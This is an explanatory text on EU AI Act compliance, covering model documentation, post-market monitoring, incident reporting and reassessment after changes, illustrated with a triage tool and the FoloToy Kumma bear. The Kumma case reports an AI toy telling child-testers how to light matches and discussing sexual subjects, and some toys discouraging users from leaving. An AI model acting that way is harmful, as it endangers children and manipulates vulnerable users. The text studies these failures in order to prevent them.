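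The model's maker must keep technical documentation for the authorities. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* sets out the contents, which include the tasks the model should perform, the kinds of system it can go into, and its architecture, training process, data, computing power and energy use. Companies that build on the model receive a smaller set of information, which must help them understand its capabilities and limitations. The *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which model makers can choose to sign, includes a form that marks who receives each item. Under the code, authorities get the items marked for them only on request, and only those strictly necessary for the task at hand, such as checking a high-risk system built on another company's model.

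The symptom checker's maker might learn that the model accepts long texts, that its training data came mostly from public websites and that its developer advises against relying on it for diagnosis. This information would not show the maker how often the model would tell someone with chest pain to stay at home.

Makers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks, meaning those that could affect the public or society on a large scale. The code of practice singles out four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation. A developer could assess all four thoroughly without testing how the model answers questions about chest pain. Some of the results may still be useful, for example if they show how easily users can prompt the model to ignore its restrictions. But Trinity College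 Dublin's *Regulatory Compliance of LLM Risk Assessments* points out that the AI Act contains no guidance on how a product's provider could use them. The project aims to fill this gap by describing both kinds of assessment in a common machine-readable vocabulary.

The app's maker therefore has to rerun its 2,000 past cases on the new model, with its own instructions and screens in place. It also needs to find out whether the supplier can change the model without notice, whether the old version will remain available, and what the app does if the supplier cuts off access.

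The provider of a high-risk system can write some of these points into a contract. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

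Article 25 gives less help to a company that turns a finished product into a high-risk one, such as an employer that uses a chatbot to rank applicants. The original provider must normally hand over documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. It has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can easily add such a sentence to its terms, and the employer would then have to assess a system it knows very little about.

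### Monitoring after sale

Providers of high-risk systems must collect and review experience from use so that they can tell when they need to correct something. Under the rule reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, they must follow a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin. This replaces the detailed template that the Commission was originally to impose. According to the amendment's preamble, the change gives providers more room to fit the plan to their own organisation.

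A good plan tracks the assumptions in the risk file. For the triage tool, counting deaths and permanent injuries would reveal problems far too slowly. With a million patients a year, the company expects underrated emergencies to cause 4.8 such cases a year, or 0.4 a month. If the model's error rate doubled, that would rise to 0.8 a month, and the company could not detect the change for a long time. Underrated emergencies are much more common. About 1,667 patients a month need immediate treatment, and at an error rate of 3% the model underrates 50 of them. If the error rate doubled, it would underrate 100, and the company would almost certainly notice.

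It can count them only if hospitals report the final diagnoses, so it needs the hospitals to agree to this before it sells them the tool. The plan should also cover the nurses, because their habits may change even if the model doesn't. The model's error rate will not show whether a year of mostly good suggestions has taken nurses back to the 60% of the first simulation.

### Reporting serious incidents

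The amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider reports the incident to the market surveillance authority where it happened. If the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model in it, the company often reports to the Commission's AI Office instead, though not for regulated products such as boilers.

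The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that the AI system caused it or probably did. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider learns of the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises a similar timetable for makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

| What happened | High-risk AI system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
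|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

For high-risk systems, the two-day limit also applies to widespread infringements, broadly those that harm people in several member states. A first report may be incomplete.

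The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. If the boiler controller poisons a family, the maker will want to send a corrected version to every boiler at once, but this could overwrite the evidence. It should first send the authority a brief notice and save a copy of the old version. It can then update the boilers immediately. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

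Providers of medical devices report injuries and deaths under device law. Under the AI Act, they report only breaches of fundamental rights law. A death linked to the triage tool and a finding that the tool discriminates against older patients could therefore go to different authorities. The company should send both reports to the people who maintain its risk file, because the same gap in the training data could explain both problems.

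It is often unclear which incidents are serious enough to report, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the threshold as vague. Harm to health must be "serious" to be reportable, but a breach of fundamental rights law need not be. Read literally, this wording could require a report for every applicant whom a ranking tool unlawfully passed over. The European Commission published its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* in September 2025, after the 2 August deadline. The draft describes incident reports as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, according to the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. No final version appears to have followed.

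The start date of the AI Act's monitoring and incident-reporting duties is debatable. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats them as applicable since 2 August 2026, and the July amendment did not postpone that chapter of the Act. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. Systems sold before those rules apply are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider selling a system today therefore probably does not have to report incidents under the AI Act. Product law may still require a report. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, for example, a manufacturer must report accidents in which its consumer product kills someone or seriously harms their health.

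### Which changes need a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's technical requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider set out in advance, in the first assessment and the technical documentation, do not count. The triage company might classify its changes like this:

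| Change | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining on the same kinds of record, as described in the documentation | No, as long as the new version passes the planned tests |
| Use on children as well as adults | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |
| A supplier replaces the language model that reads the patient's complaint | Yes, if compliance is affected |
| New colours on the nurse's screen | Normally not, though pale grey for the most urgent level might be dangerous |

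A supplier's new model is the difficult case, because the company can't tell whether the change affects compliance until it has tested the model. In practice, the company nearly always has to repeat part of the risk assessment after an unplanned model change, even if it concludes that it doesn't need a new certificate.

A plan for continuous learning needs fixed limits. If the company accepted any version that was at most 0.2 percentage points worse than the previous one, the share of underrated emergencies could rise from 2.4% to 3.6% in six months with every version passing. The company should check every version against the original 3% threshold and occasionally use new test cases, because developers who reuse the same cases every month gradually fit the model to them.

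The plan must also be specific enough to assess. "The model will improve through use" is too vague because it could cover almost any change. A notified body could check a plan that named the data sources, the parts of the model that may change, the tests each version must pass and the person who can restore the previous version. However, if a company with a narrow plan discovers a better training method, it may have to wait for a new assessment before patients benefit from the method.

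### The teddy bear that talked about matches

In November 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, published tests of four toys containing AI chatbots: Curio's stuffed rocket Grok, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, the robot Miko 3 and a small plastic robot called Robot MINI. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that the companies market the toys for children aged 3 to 12, and that some of the toys told testers where a child could find matches or knives. FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG as saying that two of the toys at times discouraged testers from leaving.

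Kumma did worst. The National (2025) reports that it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual subjects in conversations lasting more than ten minutes. AFP adds that when the testers mentioned "kink", the bear explained the subject and asked about the user's preferences. In conversations of up to an hour, it became more graphic.

The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. OpenAI told Fox Business, in a statement reported in *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, that its rules against endangering or sexualising minors bind every developer and that it monitors compliance. However, it suspended FoloToy the day after outside testers published their report. FoloToy withdrew the $99 bear for a safety audit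 and soon put it back on sale. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that in December PIRG found Kumma no longer explained matches or kinks.

News reports do not describe what FoloToy had tested before the first sale. But an ordinary assessment should have caught the matches when the assessors wrote down harm scenarios. A small child asks the bear about fire, the bear explains how to light a match, the child finds a box while nobody is watching, and something catches fire. Suppose that, over the life of a bear, one child in ten asks, the bear answers half the time, one child in 50 then finds matches unsupervised, and one such case in 20 ends in a fire that could kill. The probability is

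1/10 × 1/2 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/20,000,

which at the highest severity is a high risk. All these figures are invented, but the bear's answer is the only one the maker controls directly. If the bear gave the instructions once in 100 times, the probability would fall to one in a million and the risk to low.

The sexual conversations would have been harder to foresee. Although FoloToy could argue that the testers raised the subject and that few small children would, children repeat words they have overheard, and a bear that asks follow-up questions makes a stray word more dangerous. Testing is the step most likely to have revealed the problem, provided that the conversations were long enough, because a thousand single questions would show a developer little about how the bear responds forty minutes into a chat. Even 3,000 long conversations without a dangerous answer would show only that the rate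 is probably below 1 in 1,000. If 50,000 bears each had one such conversation a day, up to 50 of those conversations could still be dangerous. Developers therefore have good reason to limit the length of conversations and the range of subjects instead of relying on tests alone.

Common Sense Media found that some AI toys carry a "13+" label although their advertising features children aged 3 to 8. Because advertising counts towards a product's intended purpose, an EU authority could treat small children as the intended users despite the label.

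The Act bans AI that exploits a vulnerability such as age and materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* describes the ban more broadly, as covering voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children. A toy bear that urged a child to play with matches might well fall under the ban, but one that only answered a question about matches is a less certain case.

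Product-safety law would give an authority a simpler way to act. If it ordered such a toy off the market because of a serious risk, it would have to send an alert through Safety Gate, and authorities in other countries could look for the same toy in their shops. These alerts identify a product by details like its brand and model, so they would not necessarily lead authorities to a different toy with the same weakness. According to Futurism's *Toys With Emotions*, a month after the Kumma report, PIRG found similar faults in a talking bunny from another company, Alilo, which purportedly also ran on an OpenAI model. Authorities could find such products faster if alerts named the underlying AI model and sellers had to list it.

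FoloToy's remedy also changed the product. AFP found that the company's website now listed Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance, as the source of the bear's chatbot. KnowTechie later reported that customers could choose among several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, though neither FoloToy nor OpenAI had confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. These models may answer a child's question about matches differently, so a toy company that lets parents choose the model has to test the bear with each available model, and test again whenever a supplier replaces one.
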